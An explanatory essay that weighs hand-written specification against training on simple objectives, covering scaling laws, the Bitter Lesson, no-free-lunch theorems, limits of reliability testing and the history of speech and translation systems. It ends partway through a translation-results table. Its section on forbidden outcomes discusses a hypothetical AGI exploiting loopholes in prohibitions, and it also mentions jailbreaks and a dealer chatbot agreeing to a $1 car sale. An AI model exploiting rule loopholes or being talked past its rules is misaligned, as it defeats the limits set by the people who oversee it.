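# Explicit specification and training on simple objectives: which gives capability, and which gives reliability

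## Specifying behaviour and training on a simple objective

Engineers build computer systems in two broad ways. In the older way, people write down what a system must do, then write a program that does it. Compilers, which turn a programmer's text into machine instructions, are built this way, as are flight controllers. In the newer way, people take a general model with a great many adjustable numbers, pick one quantity to improve, and have a computer adjust the numbers for as long as their computing budget allows. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are mostly a product of such training. The usual claim is that writing behaviour down gives reliability over a narrow range of tasks, while training gives a wide range with less reliability.

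### Sorting and translating

Take the task of sorting a list of numbers. Two lines settle what the right output is:

1. No number is smaller than the one before it.
2. The output contains the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times.

Both lines are necessary. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies line 1, and one that returns the list unchanged satisfies line 2, but neither sorts the list. Together the lines form a specification, which is a statement of what a system must and must not do, precise enough to judge behaviour against. The specification leaves the method open, so the same two lines apply to every way of sorting a list. A specified system is one that people designed and wrote to meet a specification.

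In *Specifications*, Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024) distinguish a statement specification, which describes what a task should accomplish, from a solution specification, which describes how to verify an output. Sometimes the two coincide, as in their example "solve x³ − x = 0", where anyone can check a proposed answer by putting it back into the equation. They also coincide for sorting, so a few lines of code are enough for a checker, a program that accepts or rejects an output by testing it against a specification. Formal verification is stronger than a checker, which tests only one output at a time. It is a computer-checked mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, and for a sorting program the proof covers every possible input list.

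Nobody has such a two-line specification for translating French into English. Requiring that "the English has the same meaning and reads naturally" still leaves "meaning" and "naturally" to be defined. A sentence usually has several good translations, and which is best depends on the reader, the tone and the rest of the text. There are, however, an enormous number of examples, because people have been translating and keeping the results for centuries.

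To train a language model, the computer shows it a stretch of example text, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. A probability of one half gives an error of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. The computer then shifts all the model's adjustable numbers slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller, and moves on to the next stretch. The average of these errors is the training objective, the single quantity that training lowers (or raises, if it is something like games won). A trained system is one whose behaviour comes from adjusting a general model to data or reward in this way.

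Like a specification, an objective is precise and written by a person, but it only ranks models, for example by how well they predict text. It doesn't determine whether a particular translation is acceptable. According to Karpathy (2025), in *Verifiability*, the practical consequence is that hand-written programs easily automate what people can specify, while trained programs easily automate what people can verify. This is because training needs a task that the computer can attempt repeatedly and efficiently, with an automatic reward for each attempt.

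### Reach, reliability and changed conditions

Reach is the range of tasks and situations a system can handle at all. Reliability is how consistently a system does what it should, including under changed conditions, and how predictable and limited its failures are. Researchers measure these parts of reliability separately, and a system can do well on one and badly on another.

*The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020) gives a toy example in which the task is to return a binary number unchanged. A simple neural network trained on 0010, 1000, 1010 and 0100 learns them perfectly, and also gets 1110 and 1100 right, which it has never seen. Given 1111, however, it typically returns 1110. Every number in training ended in 0, so the network learned that the last digit is always 0. The error is due to distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system was trained or tested on and those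 it meets in use. The network makes no errors within the training distribution, so no test with even numbers would have revealed the problem. An explicitly specified program for the same task is one line long and works for every number.

A designer could have prevented the failure by forcing the network to treat every digit position alike. This would be built-in structure, or inductive bias, which is knowledge of a problem that designers put into a model's architecture, features or rules before training. In *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, Goyal and Bengio (2020) describe it as "training data in disguise", since a good assumption can replace many examples and more examples can make up for a missing assumption. They add that these assumptions can be imperfect, which shows most with large datasets. The fix for the digit network works only because the designer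 already knows that digit positions are alike, whereas people know much less about French that is both true and easy to state.

### The form of a scaling law

If data can stand in for assumptions, the question becomes how much data and computation it takes. A scaling law is a fitted curve that predicts a model's error from its size, data or training computation. The simplest one is

$$L = F \times C^{-\gamma}$$

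where L is the error, C is the training computation, and F and γ (gamma) are positive numbers that researchers fit to measurements. Taking logarithms gives log L = log F − γ log C, so on a chart with logarithmic axes the curve is a straight line with slope −γ. A larger gamma means that each multiplication of the computation removes a larger share of the error.

| γ | Error left after 10 times the computation | Computation needed to halve the error |
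|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 89% | about 1,050,000 times |
| 0.1 | 79% | 1,024 times |
| 0.2 | 63% | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 32% | 4 times |

Language models are near the top of the table. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), the first systematic study, found a gamma of about 0.050 for computation, on a trend that held over eight orders of magnitude. *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* (2026) treats values between 0.05 and 0.10 as a sign that the whole strategy is unsustainable.

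The top row is only a rough guide to how much computation an improvement takes. Text is never fully predictable, so a more careful formula adds a floor that no amount of computation can get below. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) warns that leaving out the floor can make gamma look less than half its true size. Studies often leave it out, and in the survey in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), nearly all those that fit the simple formula find a gamma near 0.05. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the law as a local empirical model whose slope can differ between experimental regimes.

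Even so, the curves predict well. OpenAI fitted one, with a floor, to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, and it accurately predicted GPT-4's final error on a body of code. Few people expected trained systems to be predictable in this way. But L is an average over a great deal of text, so two models with the same L can fail on entirely different sentences, and the curve does not predict which ones.

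F and gamma also make the argument about built-in structure precise. Suppose a clever design lowers F by 10% and leaves gamma at 0.05. Its error is then 10% lower at every scale, and a plain model needs about eight times the computation, or three doublings, to match it at its original scale. If the design raises gamma instead, its lead grows with every doubling. In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) say the common view is that architecture changes only the multiplying factor, F, and they report experiments on molecules that contradict it. Kaplan and colleagues' earlier results for language were close to the common view. When they varied the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 at a fixed model size, the error changed by a few per cent.

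### Sutton's thesis

Richard Sutton's short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) is the best-known statement of the view that computation beats built-in knowledge. Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argues that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective" because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers work as though their computing power were fixed, which makes building in their own knowledge one of the few ways to improve results. This always helps at first. But over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project, much more computation becomes available. The built-in knowledge then stops helping and even gets in the way, and a method based on search or learning overtakes the one that relies on it. Sutton bases this argument on the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

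Sutton's thesis is about performance. "Effective" means beating the champion or recognising more of the speech, and does not include guarantees. Someone can therefore accept the thesis and still think that nobody should fly in an aircraft whose controller has no specification. The thesis is also about the long run, so a hand-built system that is ahead today does not refute it. Sutton allows that knowledge and computation "need not run counter to each other", but observes that in practice they tend to, partly because time spent on one cannot be spent on the other.

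People have since stretched the thesis considerably. ICLR Blogposts' *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* separates a soft reading, that methods relying on human knowledge have historically lost to methods relying on computation, from a hard one, that scale is all anyone needs. The post argues that language models fit even the soft reading badly. A Go program can generate its own training games, but people had to write the text that language models train on, so scaling has increased the dependence on human knowledge. The post seems right about the dependence, though the original essay argued against knowledge that researchers put in by hand, which doesn't include text from the internet.

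Sutton is undecided about whether language models are a case of the lesson. He called it an interesting question in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Richard Sutton*, 2025), since the models use massive computation but also take in lots of human knowledge. He added that the lesson is an empirical observation about seventy years of history and need not apply to the next seventy. According to The Tech (2026), a student newspaper, Sutton regards large-scale pretraining as a "dead end" for superintelligence and expects more from systems that keep learning while in use.

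### Five places where design enters

Almost every system combines explicit specification with training on a simple objective. Designers can specify behaviour explicitly at five places, and an argument that is decisive at one may be irrelevant at another.

Rules are the most obvious way to specify behaviour explicitly. A rule-based translator, for example, contains a dictionary and a grammar written by linguists. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) says that people can trace the operations of rule-based systems precisely, but that these systems perform poorly outside carefully constrained settings. Sutton's thesis applies most strongly to rule-based systems for tasks like translation. It doesn't apply to sorting, because a short program already sorts perfectly.

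Architecture is the layout of the model's computations. Convolution, a standard layout for images, applies the same small pattern detector at every position, so a cat sets off the same response in the left corner as in the right. Sutton's essay lists space and symmetries among the things people should not build in, but it also says that modern vision systems keep convolution and certain invariances, so even there the boundary between what to build in and what to leave to training is unclear. One can still measure the effect of such built-in structure by training models with and without it at several scales and seeing whether gamma changes.

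People always design the training objective, and no side in the dispute proposes to do without one. Problems arise when the objective differs from what people wanted. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a policy brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares this to King Midas, who got exactly what he wished for. More computation does not obviously help, since it lowers the error on the objective that people wrote down, even if they wanted something else.

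A workflow is the set of hand-designed steps, prompts and tools around a model, also called a scaffold or harness. A translation workflow might have the model look up technical terms in a glossary, write a draft, and then revise it. Nguyen observes that a model with tools inherits their reliability but has to use them correctly. For example, a calculator does not make arithmetic mistakes, but the model still has to type in the right sum. If Sutton's argument applies to workflows, designers will end up deleting most of these steps as models improve, but whether it applies is an empirical question.

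A checker tests a model's output without changing the model. Stoica and colleagues mention a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot that agreed to sell a late-model car for $1. They propose a rule that a valid offer must exceed some price, with a monitor to enforce it. This works without a specification of good conversation. However, a checker for translations can confirm that all the figures and dates were kept but can't detect when the tone is wrong. Sutton's thesis gives no reason to drop checkers, and cheaper computation arguably makes them more useful, since a model can then produce many candidates for the checker to filter.

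### The main positions

Four positions recur, and they are less opposed than they sound, because some are about reach and others about reliability.

- Scale suffices. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, told Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), that what matters is computation, plenty of broad and good data, long training and an objective that can keep absorbing more of all this, while clever techniques matter little.
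- Built-in structure is necessary to generalise. Goyal and Bengio call more data and computation "important but insufficient" without further inductive biases, and Marcus wants explicit knowledge, reasoning and internal models of the world alongside learning.
- High stakes demand engineering to a specification. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that AI systems as critical as aircraft or nuclear plants should meet standards at least as strict, with a mathematical statement of acceptable effects, a model of the world, and a proof or a bound on the probability of harm.
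- The two should divide the work: people specify the parts they can state precisely, and training handles the rest, as in the "neuro-symbolic" systems that Nguyen describes, which join trained models to external tools.

Marcus replies to Sutton that the essay's examples come from closed-ended domains such as games and speech recognition, while common sense is open-ended. His evidence in 2020 was GPT-2, an early language model that gave seventeen as the number of frogs on a log after two of six had left and three had joined. This argument underestimated what later systems would be able to do, as Nguyen describes current ones as able to solve research-level mathematics problems. Marcus's complaint about reliability has held up better, since Nguyen also cites a model that in 2024 gave 9.11 as larger than 9.9.

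## What theory shows about assumptions, testing and incomplete specifications

Three common arguments about specification and training are sound in some form, but they prove less than people tend to conclude from them. Supporters of built-in structure often cite a theorem that no learner can succeed without assumptions. Supporters of formal verification point out that no feasible amount of testing can show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours. People who favour training answer that nobody can write a complete specification for open-ended work.

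### No free lunch

Suppose someone eats a bowl of oatmeal on three mornings and predicts each time whether it will be tasty, knowing only how the earlier bowls tasted. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) use this example in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible methods of prediction. Each method makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. So if all eight histories are equally likely, every method is wrong half the time on average, including both "the next bowl will be like the last one" and its opposite.

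David Wolpert proved general theorems of this kind in the 1990s. *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996) includes one about cross-validation, the standard practice of choosing whichever method does best on data kept back from training. Wolpert showed that choosing the worst method instead, which he called "anti-cross-validation", wins on as many possible targets as it loses on.

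However, treating all histories as equally likely is a strong assumption. It implies that the bowls already eaten carry no information about the next one, which Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue amounts to assuming learning is impossible. Wolpert also denied that all methods are equivalent in practice.

A weaker theorem does not need the premise. In the textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (2014), Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove that for any learning algorithm, and any training set smaller than half the number of possible inputs, there is a task for which a perfect rule exists but on which the algorithm has an error rate of at least 1/8, with probability at least 1/7.

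The proof takes a set of inputs twice as large as the training set, so the learner sees at most half of them. For any unseen input, each rule can be paired with another that gives the opposite answer on that input and agrees everywhere else. The training data are the same under both rules, so the learner gives the same answer under both and is wrong under one. Averaged over all rules, it is therefore wrong on half of the unseen inputs, which is at least a quarter of the whole set. For at least one rule, its error must be at least as high as this average, but a different learner that assumed that rule from the start would make no mistakes.

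### How many examples an assumption saves

An assumption can take the form of a list H of candidate rules, with |H| standing for the number of rules on it. Suppose that the true rule is on the list and that the learner picks any rule that fits all its examples. Then the following number of examples, m, is enough:

$$m = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln|H| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

Here ε is the tolerated error rate, and δ is the tolerated chance of ending up with a rule with a higher one. A rule with an error rate above ε fits one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and fits m of them with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). The chance that at least one such rule on the list fits all m examples is therefore at most |H| × e^(−εm). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula.

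Suppose a bank describes loan applicants by 20 yes/no features and wants a rule for accepting them that has at most 1% error, with 95% confidence. If the rule is a conjunction, such as "has a job and has no unpaid debts", each feature must be yes, must be no, or doesn't matter. That makes 3^20 possible rules, or about 3.5 billion, and the natural logarithm of that number is only about 22. If the rule can be anything, the bank can accept or reject each of the 1,048,576 possible applicants separately, so there are 2^1,048,576 possible rules.

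| Assumed form of the rule | Number of rules | Examples that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Anything that depends on only three features | about 290,000 | about 1,600 |
| A conjunction | about 3.5 billion | about 2,500 |
| A points score with a cut-off | at most 2^400 | about 28,000 |
| No assumption | 2^1,048,576 | about 73 million |

The last figure is larger than the number of possible applicants, and it is a loose bound. If all applicants are equally likely, a learner that memorises them needs about four million random draws. By then it has seen 98% of them, but it has learned nothing about the rest and guesses right on half of those.

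Finding a conjunction that fits is also easy. Suppose there are three features and the true rule is "feature 1 is yes and feature 2 is no". The learner starts with all six possible conditions and removes each one that an accepted applicant violates. An accepted applicant with yes, no, yes leaves three conditions, and a second with yes, no, no removes the condition on feature 3, which leaves the true rule.

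All this depends on the assumption being true. If the bank should really lend to anyone with either a guarantor or a house, no conjunction is right. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David divide a learner's error into approximation error, the error of the best rule on the list, and estimation error, which comes from having limited data. More data reduces only the estimation error. A slightly wrong assumption therefore helps while examples are scarce and hurts once they are plentiful, much the pattern Sutton describes in the history of AI. The guarantee also covers only new cases that arise in the same way as the training examples, so it does not apply if a bank trains its system in a boom and uses it in a recession.

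### Who supplies the assumptions

No-free-lunch theorems only require that a system's assumptions come from somewhere, although people often cite them as a reason to tailor each system to its problem by hand. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) points out that the theory gives no guidance on which assumptions to choose and leaves this to human design. Human design covers a wide range of choices. For example, a bank's experts could write down what they know about debts, or an engineer who knows nothing about lending could build in a general preference for simple rules.

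Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) defend a general preference for simplicity in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that outputs them. Nearly all possible datasets have no program much shorter than themselves, so the no free lunch theorem, which averages over all datasets, is mostly about patternless ones. Real datasets, however, compress well. Goldblum and colleagues argue that neural networks also favour simple patterns, and that one flexible learner can therefore handle many kinds of problem.

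Their experiments support this. They turned tables of data, such as records of airline delays, into images with one pixel per column, and trained a small convolutional network on them. Convolutional networks are built on the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related. That assumption is false for these images, but the network still did well. The researchers also measured the probabilities that versions of GPT-3, a 2020 language model, gave to number sequences. The probability fell exponentially as the formula that generated the sequence got longer. Even untrained GPT-2 models, with random weights, produced simple sequences far more often than expected by chance.

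A learner can start with a preference among rules instead of a fixed list of allowed ones. Goldblum and colleagues use a version of the bound in which ln(1/P) replaces ln|H|, where P is the weight the learner gave to a rule in advance. If simple rules get more weight, they take fewer examples to learn, and complicated rules remain possible. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls such a preference a soft inductive bias and uses it to explain why very large networks can generalise.

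A computer can even choose between architectures. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that someone could compare 100 million candidate models on 20,000 held-out examples, pick the best, and be over 99% sure that its measured error was within 3.4 percentage points of its true error. This is a strong argument against hand-picking a model for each problem, but weaker evidence that the chosen model will be reliable, because the held-out examples come from the same source as the training data.

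The preference for simplicity is still an assumption. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) calls it a special and substantive one, because what counts as simple depends on the language used to describe the rules. *The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (2026) adds that, for certain structured problems, a network can find the relevant structure in the training data without being given it in advance, and that this is consistent with the theorem. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) seems right that the remaining question is which assumptions to choose and how explicitly to encode them.

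Explicitness matters for reliability because anyone can read a symmetry that a designer wrote into an architecture, whereas researchers have to infer the assumptions a trained system has learned. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) proposes inferring them by applying the model to many small artificial datasets and studying how it extrapolates. With planetary orbits, for example, researchers can check whether the extrapolations follow Newton's laws. Researchers have to test experimentally whether hand-written symmetries also improve accuracy when training data is plentiful.

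### What testing can establish

Someone who doesn't know what a system assumes can still run it many times and count the failures. Suppose it fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the others. The chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)^n. If this chance is below 5%, n clean trials rule out that value of p with 95% confidence. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so

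$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Three thousand clean trials thus show that the failure rate is below one in a thousand, which is enough for many uses but not for aircraft. Butler and Finelli (1993) report in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that designers of life-critical systems have traditionally aimed for a failure probability between one in ten million and one in a billion over a mission of one to ten hours. By the 3/n rule, showing that a system fails less than once per billion hours takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Ten thousand copies running side by side would still need 34 years.

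Butler and Finelli extrapolated the improvement from fixing bugs, using data on six programs whose failure rates had fallen steadily as programmers removed them. Even if the trend continued perfectly, finding just the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently, two of them fail together about three times in a trillion runs. This figure is calculated from the individual rates, so nobody needs to observe such a rare event. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Programmers tend to find the same things difficult. Butler and Finelli add that the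 true rate of joint failures could be a thousand times the predicted rate, and that a 100-year test would probably not reveal the difference.

Systems that act rarely and run fast are an exception. If a program receives one input a day in use but can process a test input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time in Butler and Finelli's main example falls from 1.14 million years to 1.3 years. Many uses of language models are arguably similar, since a company can run thousands of copies at once. But someone or something has to judge each output, so the exception is most useful where a checker exists. The test inputs also have to resemble the inputs the system receives in use.

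The argument applies to anything that engineers treat as a black box, whether people wrote the program or trained it. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood concludes that the reliability one can claim with scientific justification is "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, but also states that such testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

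Engineers can inspect a specified system and attempt to verify it formally, which can give them evidence beyond testing. Johnson and Butler warn in *Design for Validation* that formal verification is tractable only if people designed the system for it, and nobody designs the billions of numbers in a language model that way. The limits of testing therefore matter more for trained systems, which have less evidence from other sources. However, Butler and Finelli do not claim that formal verification has been proven better. No experiment could compare methods at such low failure rates either, so the choice between them depends on extrapolation or on reasoning without experiments.

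### Errors over many steps

The same formula shows why small error rates matter in long tasks. If a system has an independent 99% chance of getting each step right, and any mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

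Both conditions often fail, which can greatly change the result. Suppose that a system can't read the language used in 1% of its tasks. It gets every step of those tasks wrong and every step of the others right. Its average success per step is still 99%, but it now completes 99% of the 100-step tasks. Systems can also recover from mistakes. If a checker catches nine out of ten mistakes and the system repairs those, the rate of uncorrected errors falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and success over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Calculating the reliability of a long task therefore requires knowing how errors cluster and how many get repaired, as well as the success rate of single steps.

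Early mistakes can also cause later ones, especially in a language model, which chooses each word based on the words it has already written. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) analyses how much reliability is lost this way. In code, whether a line is correct depends mostly on nearby text, as with matching brackets and consistent types, so the damage tends to stay local and a checker can find it early. In a poem, any word may depend on any other. Majumdar proves an upper limit on the extra loss of reliability for code and a lower limit for poems. Both limits are exponential in the length of the text, with unknown constants, so they do not show that the loss must be greater for a poem. An ideal checker that intermittently corrects the text can reduce the loss and never adds to it. The proofs assume that nothing the model writes later can undo an earlier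 mistake, which is a poor description of a model that rereads and revises its draft.

### Majumdar's ceiling

Majumdar also argues that many tasks have a maximum reliability which no amount of scaling can exceed. Let X be the input and Y the right output. The entropy H(Y) measures, in bits, how uncertain the right output is before one sees the input, and the mutual information I(X;Y) measures how many of those bits the input removes. The ceiling is the ratio

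$$R^* = \frac{I(X;Y)}{H(Y)}$$

The French phrase "son livre" means either "his book" or "her book". Suppose that eight English phrases are equally likely to be the right translation, so H(Y) is 3 bits, and that the French narrows them down to these two. The input then removes 2 of the 3 bits of uncertainty, so R* is 2/3. No model can do better, because a model sees only the input, and processing the input cannot add information about the right answer.

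Majumdar divides the gap between R* and 1 into a resolvable part and a subjective part. The earlier pages of the book may reveal who owns it, and giving them to the model closes a resolvable gap. Looking things up in documents and using tools help for the same reason. A subjective gap remains where the right output depends on taste. This leads to a division into three types of task:

- Fully verifiable tasks, such as arithmetic, formal proofs and code with a complete specification, have no gap.
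- Ideally verifiable tasks, such as medical diagnosis or code with an ambiguous specification, have a gap that more information could close.
- Unverifiable tasks, such as creative writing, have a permanent gap.

Majumdar's evidence is that the best scores on most writing benchmarks have levelled off well below the maximum, whereas the mathematics benchmarks that have levelled off did so near a perfect score. This fits the theory, though inconsistent grading could also keep the writing scores below the maximum.

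The theorem is correct, but its measure of reliability, R*, is a share of information, not a share of right answers. In the example R* is 2/3, yet a model that has to guess between "his" and "her" is right only half the time. If there were 1,024 equally likely phrases at the start, R* would be 0.9 and the model would still be right half the time. If the reader would accept either translation, the model would never fail, whatever the value of R*. Majumdar deals with this by counting outputs as equivalent when they serve equally well. Code reaches a ceiling of 1 only if every program that passes the tests counts as the same output. The ceiling therefore depends on what somebody decides to accept, and that decision is a large part of a specification. Majumdar also acknowledges that nobody can observe R* directly.

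The proof assumes only that the model sees nothing but the input, so the ceiling applies equally to a hand-written program and to a human translator. The ceiling is a reason not to expect scale to make up for missing information, but it doesn't favor building systems by hand.

### Writing a specification for open-ended work

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment at the time of the reply described below, has long urged AI safety researchers to supply more of the missing information themselves. In 2021 Achiam called their rejection of safety practices from other engineering fields one of the dumbest mistakes very smart people had ever made. In 2022 Achiam wrote that "we just have to sit down and actually write a damn specification". The specification would run to hundreds of pages and describe specific behaviours and error tolerances for various areas of application.

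Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who previously worked as a physicist at an engineering firm, replied in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means a system that can do the work of a highly capable person without supervision. Byrnes describes how engineers build things that have to work the first time. They know exactly what the device should do in every situation that matters, and what temperatures, vibrations and attacks it has to withstand. They have models that predict its performance from the properties of its parts. Their tests produce large amounts of data to compare with those predictions, rather than just a pass or fail.

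This last practice partly overcomes the limits of testing. A measurement that agrees closely with a detailed prediction is evidence about conditions that nobody has tested, whereas a trial without failures is evidence only about similar conditions. For example, Byrnes's former colleagues built a component for the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere, and it worked even though they could not test it there beforehand.

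Byrnes doubts that anyone could follow this procedure for an AGI that founds and runs a company. Engineers can specify that a sensor must output a certain quantity every so many milliseconds, with noise below a certain level. But when Jeff Bezos founded Amazon in 1994, nobody could have written down what he would have to do. Nobody knew how to run a modern cloud computing business, because the idea didn't exist yet. Much of the value of such an AGI would likewise come from doing tasks that nobody has imagined, by methods that nobody has invented.

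The argument is convincing for such a system, but most current uses of AI are far narrower. One commenter on Byrnes's post suggested aiming for very high reliability on limited tasks, such as a 99.99% success rate against certain kinds of hacking. Byrnes compared this to engineering a car for a warm, dry indoor track at under 10 kilometres an hour and then driving it fast in cold rain. Byrnes uses "reliability" to mean doing a specific thing in a specific situation, and "robustness" to mean continuing to do it under distribution shift. Language models may well reach 99.99% reliability in this sense. But Byrnes argues that they are not very robust, because despite years of work nobody has made one that resists all jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules.

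Byrnes thinks gradual improvement does not remove the problem. Developers can test each new system safely before release, but no safe test resembles a world with millions of AGIs that coordinate with each other and invent new technologies. The commenter's proposal seems reasonable for a narrow tool, where the gap between testing and use can be small.

### Forbidden outcomes and dispositions

A natural reply to the company argument is that people need to specify only what the system must not do. Existing law is a long and fairly detailed list of such prohibitions, as another commenter pointed out. Safety engineers also have methods for specifying them. Leveson, for example, developed techniques that start from the unwanted outcomes and work back to the states in which something outside the system's control could cause them. If lightning must never hit a device, the design must keep the device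 from being outdoors in a thunderstorm, but the engineers don't have to specify everything else it does.

Byrnes replies that an AGI that follows only the letter of the prohibitions will find loopholes, however long the list is. If it follows their spirit, he argues, the list could just as well have one item, "Don't do bad things", because making a system reliably obey the spirit of that rule is no easier or harder than making it obey the spirit of 300 pages of rules.

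The first half of the dilemma is strong for a very capable system that pursues its own goals, and weaker for today's narrower ones. For example, the minimum price for the car dealer's chatbot has few loopholes if separate software enforces it. The second half seems to overlook that a long list of detailed cases can show what a rule's writers had in mind, which even someone who sincerely wants to follow the spirit of the rule may not know. In Majumdar's terms, the cases close a resolvable gap. They do not make the system care about the rules, and Byrnes considers that problem unsolved.

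Prohibitions also specify only part of what we want from a system. A system that does nothing violates none of them, just as a sorting program that always returns an empty list never puts two numbers in the wrong order. Prohibitions can therefore make a system safer, but it still needs training or some other source of ability to be useful.

Redundancy might help with what the rules miss. Another commenter suggested that if 99.9% of a large population of AI systems behaved well, they could police the rest, much as institutions function despite unreliable members. Knight and Leveson's experiment is a reason for caution, since copies of one model share their training and probably many of their mistakes.

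Byrnes still calls the engineering practices the bare minimum for a system that has to work the first time in a very new situation, and thinks the specification would presumably have to describe the AGI's motivation or disposition instead of its individual actions. Companies already write long documents about how their models should behave, some of which describe character as well as rules. Such a document is harder to enforce than a minimum price, because no checker can determine a disposition from a single output. Evidence of the model's disposition would have to come either from understanding how the model works inside, which Byrnes thinks nobody is close to, or from observing its behaviour in a great many situations, where the limits of testing apply again.

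## How hand-built knowledge fared in chess, Go, speech, translation and vision

Every learner needs assumptions, but theory does not establish whether people should write them in by hand. The main evidence that people mostly shouldn't is historical, and Sutton's thesis rests on it. The details of each case matter because the winning systems kept a good deal of human design.

### Speech

In 1971 ARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, began a five-year project to build systems that could understand connected speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words. Most teams wrote separate modules for sounds, words, grammar and meaning, and filled each with expert knowledge. In the final tests, Harpy, from Carnegie Mellon University, understood 95% of its sentences. HWIM, an elaborate system of modules from the company BBN, understood 44%.

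Sutton describes the project as a competition that statistical methods won, using hidden Markov models. Such a model treats speech as a chain of unobserved states, roughly pieces of sounds. A computer estimates from recordings how likely each state is to follow another, and how likely each state is to produce a given acoustic measurement. To recognise a sentence, it searches for the words W that make the following product as large as possible, where A is the recorded sound:

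$$P(A \mid W) \times P(W)$$

The first factor measures how well the words explain the sound, and the second how common that sequence of words is.

Harpy fits this description only loosely. Its developers took the idea of one big network of states from an earlier hidden Markov system, but they dropped the transition probabilities and put in a hand-written grammar and pronunciations. The test was also much harder for HWIM, because its grammar allowed about 196 possible words at each point on average, compared with about 33 for Harpy's.

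The statistical approach won more clearly in the 1980s. SPHINX, a hidden Markov system that Kai-Fu Lee and colleagues built at Carnegie Mellon, got 96% of words right on a task with a 997-word vocabulary, for speakers who were not in its training data. It got 71% without information about which words can follow which, so knowledge of word order still mattered a great deal, but by then it took the form of a table of probabilities.

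In 2011 Frank Seide and colleagues at Microsoft replaced the part of such a system that scores sounds with a deep neural network. On a test of telephone conversations, the share of wrong words fell from 27.4% to 18.5%. They kept the hidden Markov model and the pronunciation dictionary, which later systems dropped. OpenAI's Whisper (2022) learned from 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts, but its designers still convert the sound to a frequency scale that imitates human hearing.

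### Translation

For decades, commercial translation programs consisted of dictionaries and rules that linguists wrote. SYSTRAN was the best known. Around 1990 a group at IBM, many of whom had worked on speech, built Candide, which learned to translate French into English from the bilingual proceedings of the Canadian parliament. It used the same product of probabilities as a speech recogniser, with the French sentence in place of the sound and the English words as W.

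ARPA had people grade both systems on scales from 0 to 1. In the 1993 results that Adam Berger and colleagues at IBM published, the trained system, Candide, scored higher than the rule-based SYSTRAN for fluency (0.58 against 0.54). It scored lower for adequacy, which measures how much of the original meaning survives (0.67 against 0.74). Candide also contained hand-written steps, such as rearranging French words into a more English order before translating them.

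Statistical systems improved as more bilingual text became available, and Google replaced SYSTRAN with its own statistical system in 2007. It switched to a neural network in 2016, when Yonghui Wu and colleagues reported that, in human evaluations on isolated simple sentences, the network made 60% fewer errors than the statistical system. The designers still added a hand-written formula that penalised translations for leaving out parts of the original.

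Philipp Koehn and Rebecca Knowles found in 2017 that which kind of system did better depended on the amount of training data. They trained both kinds to translate English into Spanish and measured BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation.

| Words of training text | Statistical system | Neural system |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 16.4 | 1.6 |
| 24 million | 24.7 | 25.7 |
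| 386 million | 28.4 | 31.1 |

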